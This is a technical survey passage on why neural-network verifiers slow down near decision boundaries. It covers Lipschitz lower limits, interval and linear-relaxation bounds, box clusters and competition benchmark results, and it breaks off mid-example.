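A Lipschitz constant for f is a number G such that the values of f at any two points differ by at most G times the distance between them. Evaluating f at the centre c of a box of width w gives the lower bound f(c) − Gw/2 for f on the box. This bound is at most Gw/2 below the minimum of f on the box, so this is a first-order method with K = G/2.

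Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, consider all deterministic algorithms that know G, evaluate f at points of their choice, and have to guarantee that their answer is within ε of the optimum. Restated for minimization, the smallest possible number of evaluations is, up to constants and a logarithmic factor,

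∫ dx / (f(x) − min f + ε)ⁿ.

When ε = μ, the denominator is f(x)ⁿ, which gives the first-order integral for a sign proof. The lower limit also contains the factor (1 − Lip(f)/G)ⁿ, where Lip(f) is the smallest Lipschitz constant of f.

The lower limit exists because the guarantee must hold for every function with Lipschitz constant G that agrees with f at the evaluated points. Too few points leave gaps among the near-optimal inputs. One can add a narrow cone to f, or subtract one, in such a gap without changing any evaluated value or making the function steeper than G allows. The algorithm's answer is wrong by more than ε for at least one of these altered functions. Choosing the points more cleverly can't remove the limit, "not even if A knows f exactly", where A is the algorithm.

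A sign proof allows an even simpler argument. An evaluation at xᵢ proves that f is positive only at points closer to xᵢ than f(xᵢ)/G. These points form a cube of width 2f(xᵢ)/G, and such cubes have to cover the whole region. Within the cube, f is at least (1 − Lip(f)/G)·f(xᵢ), so the integral of 1/fⁿ over it is at most (2/(G − Lip(f)))ⁿ. The number of evaluations is therefore at least

((G − Lip(f))/2)ⁿ · ∫ dx/f(x)ⁿ.

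The smallest Lipschitz constant of μ + (x − 1)² on [0, 2] is 2. If a program has only the valid constant 4 to work with, it needs at least 312 evaluations to prove that the function is positive for μ = 10⁻⁴ and at least 3,140 for μ = 10⁻⁶, no matter which points it chooses.

The factor G − Lip(f) is necessary. Suppose f = μ + G(1 − ‖x‖) on the unit ball, so that Lip(f) = G. One evaluation at the centre gives μ + G, which proves that f is positive at every distance below 1 + μ/G from the centre, and therefore on the whole ball. Bachoc and colleagues give a similar example in which two evaluations are enough to certify an optimum, but they consider knowing the constant exactly unrealistic for an unknown function.

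With any larger constant, a quadratic minimum requires at least about μ^(−n/2) evaluations, whatever the branching rule. A function that equals μ everywhere requires the most evaluations, and their number grows like μ^(−n). De Montbrun and Gerchinovitz explain in *Certified Multi-Fidelity Zeroth-order Optimization* (2023) that a single evaluation finds the optimum of a constant function, but certifying it takes about (G/ε)ⁿ evaluations to rule out a hidden bump. For a cone, the number of evaluations grows only logarithmically.

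Overestimating the Lipschitz constant also increases the number of evaluations needed. De Montbrun and Gerchinovitz note that if the optimum is inside the region, the lower limit grows at least like (G/Lip(f))ⁿ as G increases, so in ten dimensions, doubling an already large G raises the limit by a factor of about 1,000. If no valid constant is known, no finite number of evaluations gives a guarantee, because an arbitrarily steep bump could lie between the points.

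Fewer boxes can suffice when more is known about the function. One of Dym's methods uses only function values and an upper bound B on the second derivatives (for several variables, on the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian). The slope is zero at an interior minimizer, so if a box with centre c contains the minimizer, the minimum is at least f(c) − ½Bρ², where ρ is the distance from c to a corner. This number may not be a lower bound on other boxes, but if it is positive for every box, the minimum must be positive, because one of the boxes contains the minimizer.

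For μ + (x − 1)² on [0, 2], B = 2. One cut gives [0, 1] and [1, 2], and the number for each half is ¼ + μ − ¼ = μ, so two boxes are enough for any positive margin. This example is especially favourable because the minimizer lies on the border between the boxes. If it were at the centre of a box, the search would have to continue until that box was narrower than 2√μ.

Dym's method can't be applied directly to ReLU networks. The slope of their margin function can jump at a kink, so no finite B is valid there. But a network verifier can use the network's weights to compute separate bounds for each box. The lower limit applies only if the verifier reduces that information to a single Lipschitz constant for the whole region.

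## How fast do bounds on a neural network tighten as the input box shrinks?

The number of boxes an input-splitting verifier needs depends on the margin and on the order β and prefactor K of its bounds. Verifiers compute bounds in two main ways. Interval bound propagation passes an interval for each unit from layer to layer. Linear relaxation encloses each unit between linear functions, which keeps much of the information about how units depend on the same inputs. On ReLU networks, both methods generally give first-order bounds. But linear relaxation is exact on any box where every unit is stable, while interval propagation can be loose even on a network that is linear everywhere.

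### Interval bound propagation

A layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W and adds a constant to each result. If the input intervals have widths v, interval propagation gives the results widths |W|v, where |W| contains the absolute values of W's entries. A ReLU then leaves each interval unchanged or shortens it.

Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems*, show that the computed output range is wider than the true range by at most γw, where w is the width of the input box. The constant γ is the product, over all layers, of the norm of the weight matrix and the steepest slope of the activation function. The norm that suits interval widths is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. The convergence order is therefore at least one. Their proof uses only the fact that the excess width can't be larger than the whole computed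 width, so it leaves open whether the error might shrink faster than w.

The error of interval bound propagation generally shrinks only in proportion to the width of the input box, even in a network without ReLUs. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) compares the exact and computed ranges for a chain of linear layers. For two layers and a cube of width w, the exact output widths are the row sums of |W₂W₁| times w, while interval propagation gives the row sums of |W₂||W₁| times w. The exact widths can be smaller because terms of opposite sign cancel in the product W₂W₁, whereas interval propagation takes absolute values before multiplying. Both widths are proportional to w, so any difference between them is too.

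*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example. One unit computes 2x, another computes −x, and the output is their sum, x. For x in [0, 1], interval propagation gives [0, 2] − [0, 1] = [−1, 2]. On an interval of width w, the lower bound is w too low, so K = 1.

The error can build up quickly with depth. Suppose the input box is a square of width w and each layer rotates the plane by 45 degrees. Eight layers return every point to its starting position, so the exact output also has width w. But after every layer, interval propagation encloses the rotated square in a new upright square, which is √2 times as wide as the previous one. After eight layers the square is 16 times too wide, and the lower bound on either coordinate is 7.5w too low. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) proves that this growth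 is exponential in the depth for linear networks with orthogonal layers, which only rotate or reflect their inputs.

Mao and colleagues define tightness, τ, as the exact width divided by the computed width. For two linear layers with random normally distributed weights and d units between them, the ratio of the average widths is about √(π/(2d)), or 0.056 when d = 500. For ReLU networks, they measure tightness in the limit as the box shrinks to a point, at inputs where no unit is about to switch on or off. Tightness is often far below one even in this limit, so shrinking the box doesn't remove the relative error.

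Tightness also gives the prefactor. Let S be the sum of the absolute slopes of a linear margin function, one slope for each input. Its exact range on a cube is Sw, the computed range is Sw/τ, and both have the same centre. The lower bound is therefore too low by K·w, with

K = (S/2)(1/τ − 1).

Mao and colleagues trained a four-layer image classifier in several ways. Adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to fool the network but no interval bounds, gave a tightness of 0.001 for changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value. Training on the interval bounds raised the tightness to 0.803 but lowered accuracy from 81.2 to 63.0 per cent. For a margin function, K ≈ 500S at a tightness of 0.001 and K ≈ 0.12S at 0.803.

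Such a large K greatly increases the number of boxes. For example, if a linear margin function has two inputs, equal slopes, a tightness of 0.001 and a minimum close to zero, the count for a minimizer at a corner of the region gives about half a million undecided boxes at each width, until the boxes are small enough for the margin to affect the count. An exact method would need only one box, because the network computes a linear function.

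### Cutting the box to reduce the error

ReluVal, Wang and colleagues' 2018 verifier, reduced the error in interval bounds by repeatedly splitting the input region. Their example has inputs x in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5] and hidden units that compute 2x + 3y and x + y. The output is the difference, x + 2y. Its exact range is [6, 16], but interval propagation gives [0, 22]. Splitting the range of y in half gives [2, 16] for the lower half and [6, 20] for the upper half, which together cover [2, 20].

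They also state that dividing each input's range into N equal parts gives a combined output range that is too wide by at most 2Cw/N, where w is the width of the original region and C is a constant that depends on the network. This agrees with first-order convergence. However, their formula combines only the N boxes along the region's diagonal, which leaves out most of the region. Covering all of it takes Nⁿ boxes for n inputs, so for the five-input aircraft collision-avoidance networks (ACAS Xu) in their tests, halving the guaranteed error takes 32 times as many boxes. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018), a paper on a related verifier, notes that splitting input ranges becomes drastically less efficient as the number of inputs increases.

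With two inputs, the amount of computation is manageable, especially if the program splits boxes only where necessary. Xiang and colleagues estimated the output range of a network that predicts the position of a robot arm from two joint angles. A uniform grid needed 16,384 boxes and took 4.4 seconds. Their adaptive search used the same first-order bounds and found the same range with 397 boxes in 0.14 seconds.

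### Linear relaxation of a ReLU network

ReluVal also keeps a formula for each unit where it can. In the example above, it carries 2x + 3y and x + y forward as formulas, subtracts them to get x + 2y, and only then inserts the ranges of x and y. This gives [6, 16] without any cuts. Wang and colleagues report that these symbolic intervals reduced the error in the output bounds by about 86 per cent compared with plain interval propagation.

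The formula no longer holds at an unstable ReLU, because the output is sometimes the input and sometimes zero. ReluVal replaced the formula with constants where necessary. If the input lies between ℓ < 0 and u > 0, these constants allow any output from 0 to u, whatever the input is. This introduces an error of up to u, which can be almost the full width of the input range, h = u − ℓ.

More recent methods use sloping lines. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, set out the usual rules for a ReLU with input x:

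- If u ≤ 0, the output is exactly 0.
- If ℓ ≥ 0, the output is exactly x.
- Otherwise, the output is at least αx, for any chosen α between 0 and 1, and at most u(x − ℓ)/(u − ℓ).

(The paper prints the last denominator as u + ℓ.) The upper line is the chord joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph. DeepPoly and CROWN, two widely used methods, substitute such lines backwards through the layers to get a linear function of the inputs that lies below the margin function. The minimum of this linear function over a box is at a corner determined by the signs of its coefficients. The triangle relaxation instead uses the chord and both lower lines, 0 and x, which together enclose a triangle. A linear-programming solver then finds the lowest margin under these constraints.

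If every unit is stable on a box, all the lines equal the network's values. The margin function is then linear on the box, and substitution gives the function itself and its exact minimum, so the box can never belong to a cluster.

If a unit is unstable, the chord is furthest above the ReLU at x = 0, where the gap is

u|ℓ|/(u + |ℓ|) ≤ h/4.

The two sides are equal when the range is symmetric about zero. The triangle's lower edges lie exactly on the ReLU, so its error at one unit is at most h/4. With a single lower line, the error depends on the slope. Choosing whichever of y = 0 and y = x fits better can leave the line h/2 below the ReLU, while a line through the origin parallel to the chord is never more than h/4 below it.

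Let sᵢ be the most that the margin can change per unit change in the output of ReLU i. For the whole network, the lower bound is then too low by at most the sum of sᵢhᵢ/4 over the unstable ReLUs. Each input range hᵢ is at most a constant times w, because each layer can stretch a range only by a limited factor. The error is therefore at most Kw for some constant K, so linear relaxation is at least first-order. Only ReLUs that are unstable on the box contribute to K. Mao and colleagues cite earlier work in which only about 1 per cent of ReLUs were unstable for typical networks and input changes.

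The relaxation can also give an exact bound on a box that contains a kink. The two-unit network has margin 5 − |x₁ + x₂| on [−2, 2]². Both units have inputs between −4 and 4, so the chords give a ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 4)/2 and b ≤ (4 − x₁ − x₂)/2. Adding these gives a + b ≤ 4, so the margin is at least 1, which is its true minimum. One box is therefore enough, whereas interval arithmetic needed four.

The lower bound on 2|t| − |t| converges only linearly (order one) in the interval width w when separate ReLU units compute the two copies of |t|. On [−w/2, w/2], the relaxation allows the first copy to be 0 at t = 0 while the chords allow the second to reach w/2. The lower bound is therefore −w/2, but the true minimum is 0, so the error is w/2 however small the interval is.

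### Smooth activation functions

Some networks use smooth activation functions such as tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. A smooth curve is almost straight on a short interval. If its second derivative is at most M in absolute value, the curve stays within Mh²/8 of its chord on an interval of length h. Shifting the chord up and down by that amount encloses the curve between two parallel lines whose vertical gap is proportional to h².

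For tanh, M is about 0.77, so the curve is at most 0.096h² from its chord. When h = 0.1, this distance is less than 0.001, compared with up to 0.025 for a ReLU. When h = 0.01, it is less than 0.00001, compared with up to 0.0025. Since h is at most proportional to w, linear relaxation of a smooth network is second-order in w.

Research on global optimization supports this result. A McCormick relaxation builds a convex function below the original and a concave one above it, one operation at a time. *Convex Relaxations for Global Optimization Under Uncertainty Described by Continuous Random Variables* (2017) lists both McCormick and αBB relaxations as having second-order convergence. *Relaxation via Separable Estimators* (Zha, Villanueva and colleagues, 2026) adds that McCormick relaxations need mild smoothness conditions to converge at this rate.

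Zha and colleagues prove a similar result for their own relaxations, which bound a function above and below by sums of functions of one variable. Applying a further function to the result preserves second-order convergence if that function is monotonic, convex or concave, and has a slope that changes at a bounded rate. They can split many other functions into parts of this kind. A ReLU doesn't qualify because its slope jumps. In their test on |x₁ + x₂|, the error for boxes around x₁ = x₂ = 0 shrank in proportion to the box width, which is first-order convergence. For boxes around x₁ = x₂ = 1, the relaxation became exact once the box was small enough to exclude the kink. The error for (x₁ + x₂)² shrank with the square of the width everywhere.

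In *Global Deterministic Optimization with Artificial Neural Networks Embedded*, Schweidtmann and Mitsos (2018) applied McCormick relaxations to tanh networks, using the tightest possible convex and concave bounds on tanh itself. For one network with 47 hidden units, their solver branched only on the two inputs, whereas the standard formulation had 101 variables. This reduction made the solver more than 190 times faster. They didn't measure the convergence order of the bounds, and they warn that relaxations may become weak in large networks.

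Weak relaxations in a smooth network make K large, so a cluster can still form even with second-order convergence. Zha and colleagues say that a long chain of operations can weaken McCormick relaxations enough to cause this. Steep units can also make K large. A tanh unit that multiplies its input by 100 has h = 100w, so its error limit is about 960w². On boxes much wider than 0.01, the curve looks like a sharp step, and this limit is too large to be useful.

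### Recomputing the relaxation on every box

These orders assume that the verifier recomputes ℓ and u for each unit whenever it cuts a box. Some early verifiers didn't. Planet, which Ruediger Ehlers released in 2017, computed its triangle relaxation once and reused it in the subproblems.

Bunel and colleagues compared lower bounds from a relaxation rebuilt for each box with those from the original relaxation with only its input limits updated. They centred a box on the global minimizer and plotted both bounds as they repeatedly shrank it, for a fairly shallow network that predicts vehicle collisions and a deeper aircraft-avoidance network. Rebuilding gave tighter bounds on both networks, with a larger gain on the deeper one. They didn't estimate an order of convergence from the curves.

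The function 2|t| − |t| shows why the bound can fail to converge when the verifier reuses an old relaxation. If the relaxation was built on [−1, 1], its chords allow the second copy of |t| to reach 1 at t = 0. They still allow this after the box shrinks to [−w/2, w/2], so the lower bound stays at −1 for every w. Recomputing the chords on the smaller box gives a lower bound of −w/2. In effect, reusing the relaxation lowers the convergence order from one to zero.

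Rebuilding takes more computation per box. On a set of 20 aircraft-avoidance properties, Bunel and colleagues' program averaged 1.69 seconds per subproblem when it branched on ReLUs, compared with 0.0015 seconds for Planet. Part of this difference may come from the programming language, since Planet was written in C++ and their program in Python. Their program still verified more properties than Planet within the same time limits. Both programs branched on ReLUs and used the triangle relaxation, so Bunel and colleagues credit the improvement to rebuilding.

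### A cluster caused by forgotten dependence

A margin function with n inputs can separate the effects of looseness, dimension and margin. Let

f(t) = μ + Σ(2|tᵢ| − |tᵢ|),

with the two copies of |tᵢ| again computed by separate ReLU units. The true function is μ + Σ|tᵢ|. It has a sharp minimum of μ at t = 0, and it rises by 1 per unit of taxicab distance, so L = 1.

Divide the region into boxes of width w with a vertex at 0. In a box that begins jᵢ steps from 0 along axis i, |tᵢ| lies between jᵢw and (jᵢ + 1)w. Interval propagation uses the smallest value for the first copy and the largest for the second, which gives

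2jᵢw − (jᵢ + 1)w = (jᵢ − 1)w.

The correct minimum is jᵢw, so each variable adds an error of w, and K = n. Adding up the variables gives a lower bound of μ + (Σjᵢ − n)w. The box is undecided when

Σjᵢ ≤ n − μ/w.

As long as w is at least μ, this means that the steps add up to at most n − 1. The number of ways to choose them is the binomial coefficient "2n − 1 choose n", and there are 2ⁿ orthants (the parts into which the n axes' zero planes divide the region). The total number of undecided boxes is therefore

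2ⁿ · C(2n − 1, n),

provided the region is large enough to hold them. This comes to 12 boxes in two dimensions, 4,032 in five and about 95 million in ten.

The margin μ doesn't appear in this formula and only determines how long the search continues, because the cluster starts to shrink once w falls below μ and disappears once w falls below μ/n. Making μ 100 times smaller adds six or seven halvings. If the search halves every side of an undecided box at once, each extra halving adds 36 boxes to the proof in two dimensions and about 97 billion in ten. The total grows only like log(1/μ), as the integral estimate predicts for a sharp minimum, but in ten dimensions the constant factor makes the search impossible in practice.

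We can isolate the effect of looseness by writing each term |tᵢ| as (1 + c)|tᵢ| − c|tᵢ| and varying c. The function is the same for every c, but interval propagation now has K = cn. The table gives the number of undecided boxes at any width of at least 2μ.

| c | K | n = 2 | n = 5 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | n/2 | 4 | 672 | 1,025,024 |
| 1 | n | 12 | 4,032 | 94,595,072 |
| 2 | 2n | 40 | 64,064 | 20,510,730,240 |

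Doubling c from 1 to 2 multiplies the count by about 3 in two dimensions and by more than 200 in ten. If c is zero, the network computes each |tᵢ| only once. Interval propagation then gives a lower bound of exactly μ on the whole region, so one box is enough to prove the property in any dimension.

Linear relaxation avoids most of this error. For c = 1, cutting each axis at 0 produces 2ⁿ orthants. Every unit is stable in each orthant, so the lower bound is exactly μ. For any positive margin, the proof finishes with 4 boxes in two dimensions and 1,024 in ten.

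That result depends on the cuts following the kinks. If 0 is at the centre of a box, some units remain unstable in that box and in nearby ones. The lower bound on a box whose centre is Σ|jᵢ| steps from 0 is then μ + (Σ|jᵢ| − n/2)w. When w is at least 2μ, 1 box is undecided in two dimensions, 61 in five and 8,361 in ten. In a trained network, the kinks usually run at an angle to the axes, so input splitting can't cut along them. Even linear relaxation can then leave a cluster that grows rapidly with the dimension.

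## Do network verifiers slow down near a decision boundary?

Verifiers slowed down as the margin shrank in a 2018 experiment that varied nothing else. Most other measurements near decision boundaries are harder to interpret because they also vary the size of the region or include only instances chosen to be hard.

### Changing only the margin

Bunel and colleagues built a set of test problems, PCAMNIST, in which they could choose the margin. The networks take a few summary features of a handwritten digit (its leading principal components) and classify the digit as odd or even. The property to prove is that the score for "odd" minus the score for "even" never exceeds a constant C in the region. The margin is C minus the largest value of this difference in the region. Raising C by 10 therefore raises the margin by 10 without changing the network or the region.

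Bunel and colleagues tested a base network with 10 inputs and four layers of 25 hidden units at margins of ±1, ±10, ±50, ±100, ±1,000 and ±10,000. The property is false when the margin is negative. Each program had two hours per problem on one processor core. Properties with margins far from zero were easy to settle, and those with margins near zero were much harder. The trend was similar for all the programs, whether they branched on inputs or on ReLU units. Bunel and colleagues took this as a sign that the hard properties are hard in themselves, not just for a particular solver.

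If a verifier always halves the longest side, we can know the direction of this result before running the experiment. Changing C shifts the lower bound on every box by the same amount, so a box that is undecided at a margin of 100 is also undecided at a margin of 10. To prove the property at the smaller margin, the search has to make all the same cuts and possibly more. The experiment also shows that the slowdown is large enough to matter in practice.

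It is unclear how large the slowdown is. Bunel and colleagues plotted the runtimes but did not estimate how fast they grow as the margin shrinks. No program solved more than half of the PCAMNIST problems, which also include deeper and wider networks, so many runs ended at the two-hour limit. Whether a margin of 1 is small depends on the range of the margin function, which the paper doesn't give.

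A longer version of the study, *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), repeated the experiment with more solvers. Almost all of them showed the same trend, but one program based on a commercial optimizer had erratic runtimes. The paper warns against generalizing from a data set of only 27 problems. The evidence on margins is even more limited because the experiment varied the margin only for the base network.

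The longer version also introduced TwinStream, a set of 81 true properties with margins of 1, 10 and 100. This could have been a second test of the margin's effect, but the solver comparison pools all 81.

### Close to the boundary and still fast

A small margin doesn't always make a property slow to verify. The CollisionDetection data set contains 500 properties of a network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Ruediger Ehlers, who wrote Planet, obtained them from a binary search for the largest region around a training example in which the prediction stays the same. The search closes in on the radius at which the answer changes, so some of the properties are only just true or only just false.

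Most of the solvers that Bunel and colleagues tested nevertheless settled all 500 in about 10 seconds. The network is small, with six inputs and two hidden layers of 40 and 19 units. Their own program that branched on ReLU units and rebuilt its relaxation for every subproblem was the main exception and took much longer.

Here the nearby boundary caused wrong answers more than delays. Some programs stopped as soon as they found a solution with a margin of zero, and some of these "counterexamples" did not violate the property because of rounding errors from large constants in the programs' equations. A version that kept minimizing until it reached a negative value got all 500 right.

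The aircraft-avoidance properties (ACAS) were much harder for the same solvers, although they come from a written specification rather than a search for the boundary. Reluplex, an early verifier, solved 79 per cent of the 188 properties within two hours each. The best program by Bunel and colleagues, which chose the input to split by estimating which cut would raise the bound most, solved 98 per cent within one hour each. These networks have six hidden layers of 50 units, so depth and size probably matter more here than distance from the boundary.

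### A larger radius changes two things

Most studies approach the boundary by increasing the radius r of the allowed changes to an input. This lowers the margin, because the larger region contains the old one. It also makes the first box wider, which loosens its bounds and can leave more ReLU units unstable. If the verifier slows down, either change could be responsible.

The two-unit network shows both effects. On the square [−r, r]², its margin function 5 − |x₁ + x₂| has a minimum of 5 − 2r, so the region touches the decision boundary at r = 2.5. Interval arithmetic gives the whole square a lower bound of 5 − 4r, which is 2r too low. Raising r from 1 to 2 reduces the minimum margin from 3 to 1 and doubles the error of this bound from 2 to 4. Changing the constant 5 instead separates the two effects, as the PCAMNIST experiment does with C.

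| Radius r | Constant | Margin μ | Error of the first bound | Boxes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Compared with the first row, widening the region at the same margin raises the number of boxes from one to two, and lowering the margin in the same region raises it to four. Making both changes also gives four boxes, so the two effects don't multiply. A radius sweep would show only the first and last rows. Moving closer to the boundary than r = 2 doesn't increase the number of boxes in this example, since four are enough for every r below 2.5.

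PCAMNIST and the design of TwinStream avoid this confound. The CollisionDetection properties do not, because each has its own radius. The confound also affects the larger image tests in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, which use seven preset radii from 0.14 to 0.175 for a network with 4,804 activation units and seven from 0.11 to 0.14 for a smaller one. The paper treats the radius as a measure of difficulty, which is reasonable for comparing solvers but doesn't separate the effect of the margin from that of the region.

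### A fine sweep across the boundary

Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran one of the most detailed radius sweeps in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*. They mainly studied warm-starting, which reuses the search tree and other results from one problem to solve a similar one. As a baseline, they first solved many robustness problems from scratch.

They used three fully connected networks that recognize handwritten digits, and ten test images. For each image, they first tried 20 radii from 0.001 to 0.381, in steps of 0.02. They then moved up from the largest radius proved robust, and down from the smallest radius with a counterexample, in steps of 0.002 until the solver reached its limit of one hour per problem. The solver, SYMPHONY, is a general-purpose program for problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable ReLU has a variable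 that must be 0 or 1, indicating whether the ReLU is off or on, so branching on that variable is a form of activation splitting.

| Network | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Timed out | Solver error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mnist-net | 104 | 10 | 144 | 2 | 260 |
| mnist-net_256x2 | 118 | 26 | 138 | 1 | 283 |
| mnist-net_256x4 | 63 | 0 | 192 | 0 | 255 |
| All three | 285 | 36 | 474 | 3 | 798 |

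The solver timed out on 59 per cent of the problems overall and on 75 per cent of those for the last network. Bosman and colleagues report that timeouts were especially common where the answer changes from robust to non-robust and, citing earlier work, say that runtimes tend to become prohibitively long there.

However, most of the 474 timeouts probably have little to do with a small margin. Each fine search stopped at its first timeout, so the fine searches produced at most two timeouts per image on the first two networks. On the third network they produced at most one per image, because there was no counterexample to search down from. The fine searches therefore produced at most 50 timeouts, and at least 424 came from the coarse grid. On the third network, at least 182 of the 200 coarse-grid problems timed out, so the timeouts cover nearly the whole range of radii.

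Many of those radii are likely to be well past the boundary. Bosman and colleagues note that most of the problems they expected to be non-robust timed out, and suggest this is because SYMPHONY has no specialized method for finding counterexamples. The solver never found a counterexample for the third network, so these results don't show where that network's boundary lies.

The timeouts also depend on how the solver starts. When it could reuse results from another radius for the same image and network, it solved 191 of the problems that had timed out. The average time for these ranged from 341 to 877 seconds, depending on the network and the type of starting problem. The published tables don't separate robust from non-robust problems among the 191. Bosman and colleagues caution that their baseline is not a state-of-the-art verifier.

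### Robust and non-robust instances

A slight violation can be much easier to settle than an equally small positive margin, because one counterexample proves it. An attack (a local search that follows the margin function's slope downhill) may find one before the verifier makes any cuts.

Differences between programs are therefore largest on non-robust instances. In the 2018 tests on the aircraft-avoidance networks, Planet solved none of the false properties. It could report a counterexample only after it had fixed every unit as on or off. The programs by Bunel and colleagues sampled random inputs in each subproblem and disproved most of the false properties very quickly.

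SYMPHONY missed most counterexamples, but it found the others fairly quickly. For the mnist-net_256x2 problems used in the warm-starting comparison, solving from scratch took an average of 142 seconds for non-robust problems and 730 seconds for robust ones. These averages exclude timeouts and can count a problem more than once, because each problem appears in several pairs.

Attacks can also miss counterexamples. Just beyond the boundary, the inputs that violate the property may fill only a tiny part of the region, and the attack may converge to a different local minimum. The verifier then has to search the region as it would for a proof. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for network verifiers, includes a benchmark in which every instance has a counterexample deliberately made hard for attacks to find. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks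 Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that α,β-CROWN, a verifier built around β-CROWN, found counterexamples for all 50 instances. NeuralSAT, which came second in the competition, found 30 and wrongly declared 12 other instances safe.

### How benchmarks select hard instances

Some competition benchmarks choose their instances so that neither a quick proof nor a quick attack works. Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022), in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, describe how one of them, OVAL21, picks a separate radius for each image:

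1. A binary search finds the largest radius at which a standard attack fails to find a counterexample.
2. A second binary search finds the smallest radius at which a linear relaxation, without any branching, fails to prove robustness.
3. The benchmark uses the radius two-thirds of the way from the smaller of these values to the larger.

For example, if the relaxation first fails at 2/255 and the attack last fails at 5/255, the radius is 4/255. The benchmark contains ten images for each of three convolutional networks, which have 3,172 to 6,756 activation units. Each of the 30 instances has a time limit of 720 seconds.

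The radius at which the network stops being robust lies between the radii found by the two searches. The chosen radius may be above or below it, and may be far from it if the relaxation is loose or the attack is weak. "Hard" in OVAL21 therefore means that two particular methods fail, and a verifier with tighter bounds may solve the same instance easily. Because the benchmark deliberately excludes easy instances, its results also can't show how difficulty changes with distance from the boundary.

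This kind of selection makes verifiers look weaker than they are on ordinary images. Müller and colleagues describe a network that sorts small photographs into 100 classes (CIFAR-100) and classifies 54.6 per cent of the test images correctly. When each pixel value can change by up to 1/255, an attack succeeds on 14.2 per cent of all test images, and CROWN proves that 29.1 per cent are robust without branching. The benchmark takes its instances from the other correctly classified images, which make up 11.3 per cent of the test set. A verifier that solved only half of these would, together with the attack and CROWN, settle about 90 per cent of the images that the network classifies correctly.

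In 2025, OVAL21 was one of four sources for the Relusplitter benchmark rather than a separate benchmark. Relusplitter rewrites a network to have more unstable units while computing the same function. The rewriting leaves the margin and the region unchanged, so any extra difficulty must come from the way the network computes the function. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN solved 171 of the 220 Relusplitter instances, while the next-best tool, PyRAT, solved 77. These totals combine original and rewritten networks from all four sources, so they don't show how well current tools do on OVAL21 or how much harder the rewriting makes a problem.

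The table shows how α,β-CROWN, which won the competition, did on four other benchmarks in 2025.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Instances removed beforehand | Time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | None | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | Those that CROWN proves | 100 s | 175 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | Those that CROWN proves | 100 s | 129 of 200 |
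| Vision transformers | 3,072 | Those that an attack or a CROWN-like method settles | 100 s | 125 of 200 |

The three benchmarks with filtering have lower success rates, but they also have far larger networks and hundreds of times as many inputs, so the difference should not be attributed to small margins. The result for the aircraft-avoidance networks also shows how much difficulty depends on the verifier, because in 2018 most programs timed out on those networks' hardest properties, even with two hours per property.

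### When rounding decides the answer

Very close to the boundary, the correct answer can depend on rounding. In the 2025 competition, some counterexamples violated a property on one computer but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the results twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed a violation by up to 0.000001. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, the tolerance turned 19 of NNV's 190 robustness claims into errors and moved the tool from first place to last.

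Such a counterexample doesn't necessarily mean that the margin is tiny, because the margin function may be much lower elsewhere in the region.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) set out the 2026 competition's new, stricter rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A counterexample must lie exactly inside the allowed region. If its output violates the property only when the organizers allow an error of up to 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the counterexample no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict on an extremely close case can still depend on how the reference software rounds its calculations, whereas many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic.

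## Is a cluster of boxes the cause of the slowdown?

A cluster is only one possible reason verifiers slow down near a decision boundary. In their margin experiment, Bunel and colleagues change the margin but keep the network and the region the same. This also fixes the number of inputs, the number of linear pieces in the margin function, the number of units that are unstable at the start and the error of the first bound. None of these can explain on its own why a property with a margin of 10 takes longer to prove than one with a margin of 1,000.

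The experiment doesn't show that a cluster is the cause either, because a smaller margin lowers all the bounds equally and can leave more subproblems undecided, whatever makes the bounds loose. To tell the explanations apart, we need to know where the undecided subproblems are, how fast their number grows and what reduces it.

| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| A cluster of input boxes | Under input splitting, many of the final boxes lie near the minimizer, and a smaller margin keeps adding more |
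| Many unstable units | The work rises with the number of unstable units |
| Many linear pieces | The work rises with the number of pieces in the region |
| Loose bounds everywhere | Undecided boxes are spread across the region, and tighter bounds help far from the minimizer too |
| Many inputs | Input splitting slows down sharply as inputs are added, and activation splitting much less |
| Missed counterexamples | Only false properties are slow, and a better search for counterexamples solves them |
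| NP-hardness | Some properties are slow for every method |

NP-hardness is the least specific of these. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so unless P = NP, no method can solve every such problem in polynomial time. This result concerns the worst case over all networks, so it doesn't predict which of two properties of the same network will take longer to verify.

### Does activation splitting level off?

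Input splitting can go on forever, but activation splitting must end once it has fixed every unit, because only a linear problem remains. The number of on/off patterns doesn't depend on the margin, so the work of activation splitting should level off as the margin approaches zero.

A small example shows the difference. Let the margin function be the larger of x₁ − x₂ + μ and x₂ − x₁ + μ on the square [−1, 1]². This equals μ + |x₁ − x₂|, so the minimum is μ, all along the diagonal x₁ = x₂. The work needed to prove that the function is positive depends on the method:

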